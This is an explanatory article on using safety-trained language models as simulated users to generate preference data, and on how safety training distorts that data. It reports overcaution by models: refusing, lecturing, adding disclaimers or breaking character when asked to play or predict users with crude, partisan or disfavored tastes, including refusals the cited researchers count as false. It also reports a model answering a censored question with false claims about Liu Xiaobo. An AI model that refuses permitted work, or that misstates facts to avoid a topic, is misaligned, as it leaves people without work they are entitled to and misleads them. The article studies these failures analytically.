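# Safety-trained language models as simulated users with disfavored or offensive preferences

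## How simulated users produce preference data

A simulated user is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to speak or choose as a particular person would. Developers use simulated users to collect data on which of several answers people prefer, then train other AI systems on those data. Suppose a developer tells a model to be a 58-year-old man who loves vulgar jokes, shows it a clean joke and a dirty one, and asks which he would rather hear. The description implies that he would nearly always choose the dirty joke. The model may pick the clean one anyway, which gives a system trained on its answers false information about the man, or it may decline to play him, which gives the system no information about him.

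### Why developers simulate users

The first preference data came from people. Raters compared two answers to the same request, and developers pooled the comparisons to train one model to please the raters overall. Pooling does little harm when people agree on what a good answer is, but it favors the majority when they disagree. If 70 of 100 raters prefer clean jokes, a model trained on the pool learns to tell clean jokes to all 100. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) points to a growing body of work which holds that a single aggregate preference is not enough when users disagree systematically. The alternative is pluralistic alignment, which means training AI systems to reflect the differing values of many people rather than those of one average user. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes versions that fit a separate scoring model to each segment of the population,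 and finer-grained versions that treat each person's tastes as their own.

People differ a good deal in which answers they prefer, even to everyday requests. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday chatbot requests and chose among four answers to each. The researchers hand-picked three of the four, one balanced and two at opposite ends of a known dimension of values, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning. In every country the participants spread widely along these dimensions. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of their answers fell at the secular and individualist end, a position that matched only 41% of the human preference scores. (Another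 language model sorted these answers, with 80 to 91% accuracy on answers whose leaning the researchers already knew.) A developer who wants to know what many kinds of people like therefore cannot infer it from a model's default behavior and has to collect data on them.

Preference data costs far more to collect from humans than from AI models. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and one from an AI model less than a cent. At those rates, 100 comparisons from each of 1,500 people would cost about $150,000 or more, and the same number from 1,500 simulated users would cost less than $1,500. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026), which trains a system to rewrite fact-checking explanations for different readers, takes its preference labels from language models conditioned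 on reader profiles to avoid the cost of collecting them from humans at scale.

Developers also use simulated users to represent people whom human datasets miss. PRISM, a dataset of preference ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries gave to chatbot answers, is one of the most diverse human collections released, but *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that PRISM's sample still skews toward White, Western and English-speaking people. A man who likes dirty jokes and has little interest in rating chatbots may never sign up for a study, but a developer can write a description of him in a minute.

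Simulated users also make tests easier to repeat. A developer who changes a training method wants to test the new version on the same judges as the old one. Kirk and colleagues went back to the PRISM participants two years later and ran a new experiment with 530 of them, paying each £12 an hour for about 52 minutes. The total of roughly £5,500 is manageable, but a developer can't call 530 people back every time a model changes. Simulated users are always available, and *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) gives this as its main reason for building a test population out of them. According to Kirk and colleagues, academic researchers now typically use simulated users, not real people, to evaluate methods that learn individual preferences.

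### From a persona to a reward model

The process starts with a persona, a written description of the person the model is to play. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), a review of published persona experiments, gives examples ranging from one line in the first person ("I am a woman. I have 2 kids.") through direct instructions to the model ("You are a conservative person.") to rows of survey data that list an age and a score for each personality trait. Some researchers skip the description and draw the persona from a real person's chat history.

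Next the developer picks a prompt, a request that a user might make of a chatbot, such as "Tell me a joke about marriage." A language model, often a different one from the simulated user, writes two answers. The simulated user's choice can reveal a taste only if the answers differ on it. If both jokes are clean, the vulgar man's choice doesn't show whether he prefers vulgar jokes. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in ordinary preference data. Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling the same model several times, and in 60 to 80% of cases a set of four such answers contained none that expressed traditional values or none that put security first. The models evidently could write such answers but did not by default, since asking one model to write four answers together that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

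The simulated user then reads the persona, the prompt and both answers, and picks the answer the person would prefer. In earlier systems, the developer compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer labels A and B. Now, as Lambert describes, the model more commonly writes out its reasoning before it picks a label. Either way, the result is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one a given user prefers. The developer repeats this across thousands of prompts and personas.

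From the pairs the developer trains a reward model, a model that scores answers by how much people would prefer them. Scores do not appear in the data, which hold only choices, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The chance that someone prefers A depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Equal scores give an even chance. If the dirty joke scores 2 points more than the clean one, the reward model's predicted chance that the man chooses the dirty joke is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88.

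Training adjusts the model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The adjustment for each pair is proportional to the probability the model had given to the option not chosen. With the 2-point gap above, a record of the man picking the dirty joke widens the gap with a weight of 0.12, while a record of him picking the clean joke narrows it with a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. The arithmetic is the same whether the record came from the man himself, a faithful imitation of him, or a language model that avoided the dirty joke because it was dirty.

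Once the reward model is ready, the developer trains a chatbot to produce answers that score well. Some methods skip the separate reward model. Kirk and colleagues used one of these, direct preference optimization, which applies the same S-shaped function to the chatbot's own probabilities. This training makes the chatbot more likely than before to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one.

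An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score for all users. A personalized preference model gives scores that depend on the user, so a dirty joke can score high for a 58-year-old man and low for his sister. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) formalizes this by assigning each user u a hidden reward function R_u. For a query q with two candidate answers, the data show only the sign of R_u(q, answer 1) − R_u(q, answer 2), which indicates which answer the user prefers but not by how much. The model has to approximate R_u from a small number of such comparisons, and it is evaluated on the share of comparisons in which it predicts the user's choice correctly. When a language model simulates the user, this share measures agreement with the simulator, so a personalized preference model could predict every choice correctly and still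 be wrong about what the real person prefers.

### How training changes what a model will say

Developers train a language model in two stages, and the simulated user's manners come almost entirely from the second.

In the first stage, the model is trained on an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model trained only in this way is called a base model. It will continue a sermon from the opening lines, and it is likely to add a fourth post to three from a forum for filthy jokes. Some researchers favor base models for playing users because they have no settled character.

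Post-training, the second stage, turns the base model into a post-trained model, which follows instructions and behaves as an assistant. It usually begins with demonstrations, which are requests paired with good answers that the model learns to imitate. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline or avoid harmful or offensive output. It can begin here, with refusals among the demonstrations, such as a polite answer declining a request for a racist joke. The model becomes more likely to refuse requests that resemble those in the examples, and an instruction to speak as a man who likes offensive jokes may resemble them closely.

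The developer next trains the model on ratings, using the same method as the joke experiment. Raters compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward model to their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. If the raters mark down insults, slurs and reckless advice, the model produces fewer of them. Ratings also affect more of the model's behavior than all-or-nothing refusals do, because raters can choose between two acceptable answers. If they slightly prefer the gentler one across many thousands of comparisons, the model becomes gentler overall.

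Language models can also serve as the raters. Lambert describes Constitutional AI, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in 2022, as the earliest documented large-scale use of AI-made data in this kind of training. The method starts from a list of written principles, called the constitution. A model drafts an answer, checks it against a principle (for example, whether the answer encourages violence), and revises it. It repeats this with other principles, and the developer then trains on the final versions. For the ratings, a language model receives a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and picks the answer that is better and closer to the principles. These picks become preference pairs, through which the developer's written rules shape the model's behavior without a person needing to make any of the choices.

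Safety training does not necessarily erase what the model learned about crude or bigoted people in the first stage. Zhang and colleagues say that models know about the values in their study, and that only the models' default behavior leans one way. But a simulated user has to act on such knowledge in its speech and choices. To represent everybody, the developer needs a model that can talk and choose like any user, and these models have learned in safety training not to talk like some users.

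Collecting more data will not correct a simulated user's systematic bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI preference data have low noise and high bias. When tired human raters click the wrong joke, their mistakes don't consistently favor one kind of joke, so they tend to average out over many comparisons. But a simulated user that avoids dirty jokes will tend to keep avoiding them, however many pairs it compares.

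### How far researchers check their personas

Persona experiments are now a standard method. Batzner and colleagues searched the leading conferences in AI and language processing for papers with "persona" in the title or abstract, and found 63 peer-reviewed studies from January 2023 to April 2025 that ran experiments with language models. Personalization was the main task in 28 of them. Only 22 of the 63 (35%) discussed in their main text whether their personas were representative of anyone. Twenty-seven targeted an undifferentiated "general population". In 38, the researchers constructed the whole interaction in ways unlikely to resemble how people use chatbots.

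The review leaves out preprints, workshop papers and work that uses different terms for the same thing, so it undercounts the relevant studies. It also covers all kinds of persona experiments, including tests for social bias and dialogue consistency, so its 35% is not an estimate for preference datasets specifically. In the review, a set of personas is representative if it reflects the relevant population, but a preference dataset needs more than that. Even a set that matches the census exactly could yield the wrong choices if the model plays only some of the personas faithfully.

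Kirk and colleagues compared simulated users with real people. Each of their 530 participants talked with four chatbots on several topics and ranked them. The researchers then gave GPT-4o, a post-trained model from OpenAI, each participant's demographic details, self-described values and stated wishes for how an AI should behave, and had it rank the same four chatbots in that person's place. Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings were close to the real ones, and the chatbot strengths implied by the two sets of rankings had correlations of 0.98 and above. The simulated rankings were much less accurate for individuals. GPT-4o named the participant's favorite chatbot in 40.1% of trials when it read their actual conversations and in 32.3% when it held the conversations itself, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own scores for the four chatbots agreed with their rankings about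 the favorite 68.8% of the time, which is a fairer ceiling for GPT-4o's accuracy than 100%.

A developer can use a simulator with that record to learn which chatbot is more popular overall, but personalization depends on individual choices, where the simulator did badly. The experiment cannot show how much of the shortfall comes from safety training, because GPT-4o played every simulated user and a short profile omits most of what makes a person prefer one answer over another.

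## Which preferences are in question

A disfavored preference is a view or taste that safety training discourages a model from expressing, whether or not it harms anyone. The definition depends on the model's training, so one company's model may avoid a taste that another's expresses. Even a widely shared preference can be disfavored. For example, a model may avoid gore even though gory films draw large audiences. The term is not a moral judgment, so it does not cover a cruel opinion that no rater or rule ever penalized.

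### Five kinds of disfavored preference

| Kind | Example | Whom it can harm if a chatbot goes along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpopular but ordinary opinions | A woman thinks that giving to charity is a waste of money | Nobody directly |
| Partisan views | A man wants his government to ban all handguns | Nobody directly |
| Crude or dark tastes | A man wants the dirtiest joke available | Nobody |
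| Tastes for personal risk | A climber wants to go up without a rope | The climber |
| Views or wishes that demean or endanger others | A man wants help frightening his neighbor | The neighbor |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) similarly distinguishes preferences that work against the holder's own interest, through short-sightedness or lack of information, from preferences that conflict with the interests of others. One of its examples of the second kind is a participant who wants an "anti-woke" chatbot that argues its side. In the table, this would count as a partisan view, since arguing politics with a willing user does not in itself demean anyone. Reasonable people will classify some cases differently.

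Safety training can discourage all five kinds because developers and raters often count more than harm as a safety problem. In Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), *DICES Dataset*, raters judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. The questions covered serious harm and hatred against groups, but also misinformation, political affiliation and the promotion of brands. The political question included engaging with any controversial topic, which would cover many unpopular opinions. A rater who answered "yes" to any question was counted as judging the conversation unsafe. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people, reuses the DICES ratings with an overall question that also covers unsafe advice and explicit material. A chatbot that cheers on the climber, tells the dirty joke or argues for a handgun ban can therefore get the same label as one that threatens violence,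 and a model trained on these labels would learn to avoid all of it. The researchers built DICES for evaluation and research, so it shows what they counted as unsafe but not what any company trains on today.

A view can also become disfavored without anyone writing a rule against it. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personalisation within bounds* that some early systems relied on few raters. In one project five contractors supplied half of the data, and in another about 20 workers supplied 80%. If most of such a small group finds the charity skeptic a little unpleasant, the model will learn to sound less like her. The paper also cites an experiment by Perez and colleagues in which more training on human feedback led a model to express more polarized views on gun rights and immigration, and more liberal views overall. That experiment is too old to describe current models, but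 it shows that training on ratings can shift a model's political views.

### Voicing, choosing and predicting

Developers ask language models to do three things on a user's behalf. In voicing, the model writes what the user would say. In choosing, the model role-plays the user and picks the answer the user would pick. In predicting, the model states, without role-playing, which answer the user would pick.

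Suppose Frank, the 58-year-old who loves vulgar jokes, needs one for a friend's stag party. A developer tells a model to be Frank and write his message to a chatbot, and the model asks for "something cheeky but tasteful for the groom." The model has failed to voice Frank, who would never write that. The developer then describes Frank to the same model, shows it a clean joke and a dirty one, and asks which Frank would prefer. This time the model correctly predicts that he would prefer the dirty one.

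The two results are compatible because the tasks require different output. Frank's message has to contain some of his crudeness, while the prediction is a single letter, A or B. The prediction also reads like an ordinary comprehension question about a third person, so it may be less likely to trigger a refusal than an instruction to be Frank. Choosing as Frank falls between these tasks because the answer is again one letter, but the model has to give it as Frank and write any reasoning in the first person. If the model avoids writing "I want the filthy one" in that reasoning, it may end up choosing the clean one.

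A preference dataset records only choices, so a developer could fill one with predictions and never ask the model to speak as Frank. In a simulated conversation, the model also has to speak as him. GPT-4o was less accurate in PRISM-X when it had to hold the conversations itself, which is some evidence that speaking as a user is harder than predicting the user's choices. But Kirk and colleagues also found that the simulated users talked about different topics from the real ones, so GPT-4o was ranking different material, and some of the gap would have appeared even if it had imitated the users perfectly. When it judged the real conversations, GPT-4o did about as well on those where the participant had set out to discuss something controversial as on the rest. Controversy alone therefore did not make its choices less accurate, but a person can discuss a controversial subject without holding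 any disfavored view.

People also don't always choose what they say they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed the records of 1,396 PRISM participants who, before rating any answers, had stated how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them. Participants who put a high priority on a quality gave better ratings to models that other people found strong on it, but not to individual answers that scored higher on the researchers' text-based measures of it. Concrete requests were more informative, since participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. Information about the individual improved accuracy in predicting held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points. A persona based on Frank's stated values may therefore leave out what decides his choices.

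### Hard cases

The kind of preference depends on what satisfying it would do, and to whom. The words used to express it are a poor guide. A horror fan who asks for a detailed disembowelment uses violent language, but he wants to be frightened by a story, and nobody gets hurt. His preference is a dark taste, however graphic the story becomes. It would become a different kind of preference only if he wanted the story for another purpose, such as sending it to a former girlfriend to scare her.

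The comedian who wants slurs in a script is harder to classify because the same words can serve opposite purposes. The comedian has crude taste if the audience is laughing at a bigoted character who says them, but the script demeans people if the joke is that the group deserves the slur. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found disagreement among human raters in a related case. More conservative raters gave higher racism ratings to posts in African American English that contained a form of a racial slur Black speakers have reclaimed. The researchers note that the word's meaning depends on who is speaking and who is listening. A preference pair that records two scripts and a choice omits this context unless the persona includes it.

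A gambler who wants to hear that his luck will turn has a taste for personal risk. If he is betting the family's rent, he also endangers his children, and the chatbot may not know whether he is. His preference may also change, so that he wants encouragement on Saturday night but wishes on Monday that someone had talked him out of betting. If the gambler would choose the encouraging answer on Saturday, a simulated user asked to predict that choice should pick it too, but that doesn't mean a chatbot should give it to him.

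A voter who opposes immigration holds a partisan view, even though immigration limits may hurt the people they keep out. If possible harm to others kept a view from counting as partisan, nearly every position on taxes, war or policing would be excluded too. It is more useful to look at what the voter wants from the chatbot. If he asks for the best case for lower immigration, he wants an argument that his opponents can answer, but if he asks for a speech that calls immigrants vermin, he wants a group degraded. A model that has learned to avoid the whole subject may treat the two requests alike, and the data would then misrepresent the many voters who would only ever make the first.

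The user who wants an ethnic group mocked is the easiest to classify, since he is asking for contempt for other people. A user who belongs to the group and wants jokes for his cousins is closer to the comedian. The first user is also the hardest to simulate, because an accurate record of his choice has to show him picking the mockery. Whether a chatbot should learn the preference from such a record is a separate question.

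### How far people disagree

PRISM shows that real people differ widely in what they want from a chatbot. In late 2023 Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold two conversations about anything, two about their own values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models. In the sample chosen to represent the United States, even the most popular model was the favorite only 45% of the time when shown beside three others chosen at random. Participants also disagreed when they had asked the same thing, as when seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. Refusals lowered ratings more than disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" did, but these and other features of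 form explained only 6% of the variation in ratings.

PRISM's participants disagreed about how important safety is. They rated it 80.5 out of 100 on average, but Chen and colleagues report a standard deviation of 25.1, compared with 16.2 for factuality. The dataset records much political and moral disagreement, but it is less useful for studying the crudest preferences. By its researchers' measure, only 0.06% of the material is toxic, so it contains very little bigotry. It also skews Western, leaving some large countries almost unrepresented. *PLURAL* (2026), which describes a newer dataset of values from several countries, counts nine PRISM participants from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil.

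In DICES, safety experts were stricter than members of the public. Aroyo and colleagues had 104 American raters judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The majority verdict differed from an in-house expert's on 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%, even though a rater's verdict counted as "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question. The experts also wrote guidelines for raters, so part of the gap may come from knowing the rules better. A model trained to the experts' standard will learn to avoid some things that most of these raters accepted.

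Tolerance of crude language and tolerance of demeaning language are separate traits. Sap and colleagues showed 641 Americans 15 short posts, including five that expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing and five that swore without insulting any group. More conservative participants found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and the swearing more offensive (0.17). A simulator that makes every conservative more tolerant of all offensive language would therefore be wrong about swearing. The correlations are modest. Political leaning accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts and 3% for the swearing. Both Black and white participants found the anti-Black posts quite offensive on average (3.85 and 3.59 out of 5). In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, people who endorsed racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts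 less offensive, but political leaning was not significantly associated with those ratings.

More recent studies also find differences between groups, most of them small. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers, and men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 raters judge 1,000 AI-made images. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers had picked images that divided earlier raters. Raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Groups differed less when predicting others' reactions than when reporting their own. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57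 for their own reactions and 0.53 for their predictions, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

People with direct experience of a harm can disagree about it too. In *DisaBench* (2026), annotators with experience of disability judged whether chatbot answers were harmful to disabled people, and they disagreed on 143 of 525 cases. They agreed least about pity. A further rater settled the disputes, judging 57 of the answers harmful and 86 safe.

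A person's views on such matters are hard to predict from their demographic profile. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 chatbot requests for harm from 0 to 100. Most of the requests were borderline, the range where political topics and edgy humor tend to fall. Raters disagreed most about requests of middling to high harm. Their demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included interactions between traits, while features of the requests explained 27.3%. The requests ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, which left less variation for differences between raters to explain. Even so, a persona that lists age, sex and politics gives a model little information about what would offend that person.

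## Models that refuse to play a user

A model told to play Frank and choose between two jokes can fail in several ways, some of which are easy to mistake for an answer.

### Forms of refusal

In a flat refusal, the model declines the request, so the developer has no simulated user's choice to record. A model may also lecture, commenting on the persona's views instead of expressing them, even when those views aren't hostile. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) quotes a model that was asked to give the opinion of someone who likes Asian people. The model praised the sentiment, warned that generalizing about a group can perpetuate stereotypes, and suggested a better way to phrase it.

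A disclaimer does less damage than a refusal. Playing Frank, the model picks the dirty joke but adds that such humor can hurt people. The developer can still use the choice if the software can find it in the text. In a simulated conversation, though, the disclaimer also goes to the chatbot, which then responds as if Frank had apologized for his jokes, which he would never do.

A model that breaks character drops the persona and speaks as an AI assistant, sometimes partway through an answer. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that opened as a 32-year-old Black woman and then identified itself as an AI. A model can also claim to have no preference, for example by saying that an AI has no personal opinions or that both jokes have their merits. The second reply is hard to detect as a refusal because real people are sometimes indifferent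 too.

Developers who use another language model to check the simulated user's work may miss some of these failures. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of how language models judge answers, includes a case in which someone greets the chatbot as Obi-Wan Kenobi. One reply plays along, and the other explains that the chatbot is an AI. Of 21 language models, 12 preferred the reply that broke character. Six of seven human judges preferred the role-play, and the seventh chose neither. This single contested case can't show how often model judges prefer a break in character.

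Some refusals are in character. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) tested models on programming tasks while they played various people, including a research librarian called Linnea. Anthropic's Opus often declined in character, in one case offering to find three books and a database tutorial instead. Its average score for correct code fell from 0.92 to 0.67, although nothing in the persona told it to avoid coding. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never declined as Linnea. A real librarian might answer as Opus did, so treating every "I can't" as a failure to play the user would misclassify some faithful role-play. But many librarians can program, so Opus may also have exaggerated the role.

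### Base and post-trained models with the same personas

Lyman and colleagues ran the main comparison of base and post-trained models in this role. They tested both versions of six open models: two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Both versions of a model share the same first stage of training, so differences between them come from post-training. The researchers call the post-trained versions "aligned".

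Their first study tested whether a model would take on a persona and give an opinion that fit it. Each prompt was an unfinished first-person statement. It named a group the speaker belonged to, said whether the speaker liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group of the same type, and stopped where the speaker's opinion of that group should begin. A persona might be a Muslim who dislikes atheists, or a Democrat who likes Republicans. The groups covered gender, race, religion, sexuality and political party, with favorite color as a harmless comparison. Each of the 12 models completed 450 prompts once, giving 5,400 answers. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with human coders nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

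The base models refused about 2% of the time, and the post-trained models up to ten times as often. The post-trained models lectured more often than they refused. With exactly the same prompt, about 40% of their answers moralized, compared with about 1% of the base models' answers. These figures are averages over the six pairs, so they don't show differences between individual models.

Part of this gap comes from the format of the prompt, because a post-trained model is likely to read an unfinished sentence as a user's message and reply to it. One model thanked the speaker for being honest about their identity, which makes sense as a reply but not as a continuation. Lyman and colleagues therefore tried two added instructions with the post-trained models. One asked the model to complete the sentence, and the other also told it not to editorialize or respond as an AI assistant. Models presented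 themselves as assistants in up to about two-thirds of answers, and still did so in almost a quarter with the fuller instruction. Refusals became more common with the added instructions. The researchers suggest that a model forbidden to comment may refuse instead, so a developer who forbids commentary could end up with fewer answers.

Even with the fuller instruction, the post-trained models expressed the persona's opinions less reliably than the base models. Nearly 80% of the base models' answers matched the attitude in the prompt, almost 20 percentage points more than for the post-trained models. The gap was widest when the persona disliked the group. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the base models' answers were negative, compared with only about 9% of the post-trained models' answers. Even if all of those came from prompts that specified dislike, the post-trained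 models expressed the negative view in at most about 27% of the cases that called for it. They did slightly better than the base models when the persona was neutral.

Hostility alone does not explain which personas post-trained models had trouble simulating. When the groups were political parties, base and post-trained models were about equally likely to give an opinion and to match the persona's attitude. Some of the largest gaps between base and post-trained models appeared when the groups were defined by favorite color, where post-trained models were much less likely to give any opinion. Disliking people who prefer orange is hardly dangerous, so avoiding harm cannot be the only reason post-trained models gave fewer opinions.

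The researchers also asked the same personas what they thought of cargo shorts. The gaps between base and post-trained models shrank, and the post-trained models were slightly more likely to give an opinion. This control shows that post-trained models can voice first-person opinions, including negative ones, when the subject is clothing rather than people. It also limits what the study implies about Frank, because his taste in jokes is a different subject from either, and the study didn't test vulgarity, recklessness or cruelty.

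### The same models describing political parties

The second study compared the models' answers with those of real people. In 2019 Rothschild and colleagues asked Americans for four words describing Republicans and four describing Democrats. In 2023 Argyle and colleagues repeated this with an early version of GPT-3, a model with little post-training. Lyman and colleagues gave their 12 models the ideology, party, socioeconomic status, age and gender of each of the 1,322 human respondents and asked for the same two lists. They told the post-trained models to answer as that person and to give only a list of four words.

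Refusals fell below 0.1% for both base and post-trained models, even though the subject was still what people think of other groups and many of the personas were strong partisans. Two changes may explain the drop. The task left no room for comment, and it concerned political parties, where the first study had found little difference between base and post-trained models. Both changes were made at once, so the results can't separate their effects. Either way, a refusal rate measured on one task is weak evidence of the rate on another.

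The base models had more trouble with the format. Five of the six supplied four words and then kept writing. One repeated a sentence about the persona until it ran out of space, and another added the task of describing the other party. Four of the six post-trained models gave four words and stopped. Mixtral explained each of its words. The smaller Gemma 2 usually gave only one word in either version, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

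When the post-trained models did answer, their words were more positive, less negative, less extreme and less likely to mention social groups than those of the base models. This brought them closer to the human answers in mentions of social groups but moved them further away in extremity. The base models had been harsher than the human respondents, and the post-trained models were kinder than them. Human respondents and base models used more negative and extreme words for Republicans than for Democrats, and post-training greatly reduced that difference. The post-trained models did better when GPT-4o guessed the persona's own party from the four words. In every pair of base and post-trained models except the smaller Llama 3, GPT-4o's success rate on the post-trained model's answers was closer to its success rate on human answers.

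Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is better for every purpose. A base model will voice views that post-training suppresses, but it follows instructions less well and makes more errors. A post-trained model keeps to the format but is more likely to refuse or to leave out hostility. They advise researchers to test candidate models on the actual task, and to collect at least a small human sample when the distribution of answers matters. A developer collecting preference data needs the model to give a clean A or B and to pick the one Frank would.

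The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, are small or medium-sized, and are all open. The studies could not include OpenAI's or Anthropic's models because those companies do not release the base versions needed for comparison. The studies are good evidence that post-training causes refusals, but their percentages should not be applied to current models.

### Who is asking and who is being played

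Refusals also depend on details about the user that are irrelevant to the request. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) showed this with GPT-3.5. In each conversation, a made-up user first mentioned their politics, age, gender, ethnicity or favorite American football team, then asked for something the model sometimes refused, such as a way to cheat on tests or an argument for a political position.

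GPT-3.5 tended to refuse requests for arguments that the user would probably disagree with. It refused requests with a conservative slant 76% of the time from liberal users and 44% from conservative users. It refused requests with a liberal slant 68% of the time from conservatives and 40% from liberals. The user's favorite football team had a smaller effect. Los Angeles Chargers fans were refused more often than fans of any other team, exceeding Philadelphia Eagles fans by 5 percentage points for forbidden information and 10 for left-leaning political requests. The more conservative a team's real fans were, the more GPT-3.5's refusals to users who supported that team resembled its refusals to declared conservatives (a correlation of 0.42).

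The rates are high partly because the researchers kept only requests that the model had refused for some users and answered for others. GPT-3.5 also wrote the introductions, and two sets written for the same ethnic group could produce different refusal rates on requests for forbidden information. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, and it concerns the person making a request, not a person the model is playing. It still matters for preference data because simulated users talk to a chatbot. If the chatbot refuses some of them more than others, the ones it refuses more often have fewer real answers to choose between, however well the simulator plays them.

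The broadest measurements of how refusals vary with the person being represented come from *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 16 open models 15 one-line personas, such as "a Muslim person" or "a man", and three tasks. Averaged over the models, the refusal rate was 14.7% for rating how offensive a text was, 5.6% for rating how polite it was, and 1.4% for deciding whether one sentence followed from another. All the requests were legitimate, so the researchers count every refusal as false.

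Their prompts asked models to predict how such a person would label the text, not to play that person, and some models still refused, so asking about the user in the third person doesn't guarantee an answer. Some models seem to have refused because they were asked to guess the views of a racial group, whichever group it was, since they refused for white personas (12.3%) nearly as often as for Black ones (14.7%), but much less often for "a man" (4.3%). In two models, the persona caused practically all the refusals on the offensiveness task. With a persona, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B refused 17.3% of the time and the medium-sized Gemma 2 refused 13.2% of the time. Without one, Qwen never refused and Gemma almost never did. Across the whole experiment, however, the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task and then the persona.

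Refusal rates also depended on the answer format. The researchers let the model answer freely in a third of the prompts and told it to reply with only a label in the rest. In the offensiveness task, the medium-sized Gemma 2 refused 39.7% of the prompts that allowed a free answer, and these made up nearly all of its refusals. Qwen1.5 32B's refusals also came almost entirely from these prompts. Only the two Llama 2 models, the oldest of the Llamas tested, refused at high rates in every format.

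### Models developed in China

What a model refuses also depends on its developer's country. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, including protests, dissidents, ethnic minorities and Taiwan, and repeated each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. Llama 2 and OpenAI's models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the same questions.

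Language and training data could explain some of this, since Chinese text has been censored for decades. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but the gap between models from China and models from elsewhere was much larger. That gap narrowed considerably on 30 questions about less sensitive subjects, which would be surprising if the models from China were simply less capable. Pan and Xu think regulation is an important cause. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI in China to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. ChatGLM, which refused least, is based on a version released before the rules took effect. One early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu say their study cannot establish cause.

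Some refusals took the form of false information, which a count of explicit refusals would miss. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu asked direct questions and did not have the models play anyone, so their rates do not carry over to simulated users. Still, a developer who wants to simulate the preferences of a supporter of Taiwanese independence may find that a model made in China avoids the subject, while an American model answers. That person's politics are a disfavored preference in China, discouraged by law as well as by raters. Switching to a model from another country may solve the problem for one persona but create it for another.

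### Whether newer models refuse less

Newer models refuse less in some families and more in others. These are the rates that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found on the offensiveness task, for older and newer models of the same or similar size:

| Family | Older model | Refusals | Newer model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen1.5 32B | 17.3% | Qwen2.5 32B | 0% |
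| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 7B | 0.2% | Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% |

The researchers found refusals by searching for openings such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so the table leaves out any refusals phrased another way.

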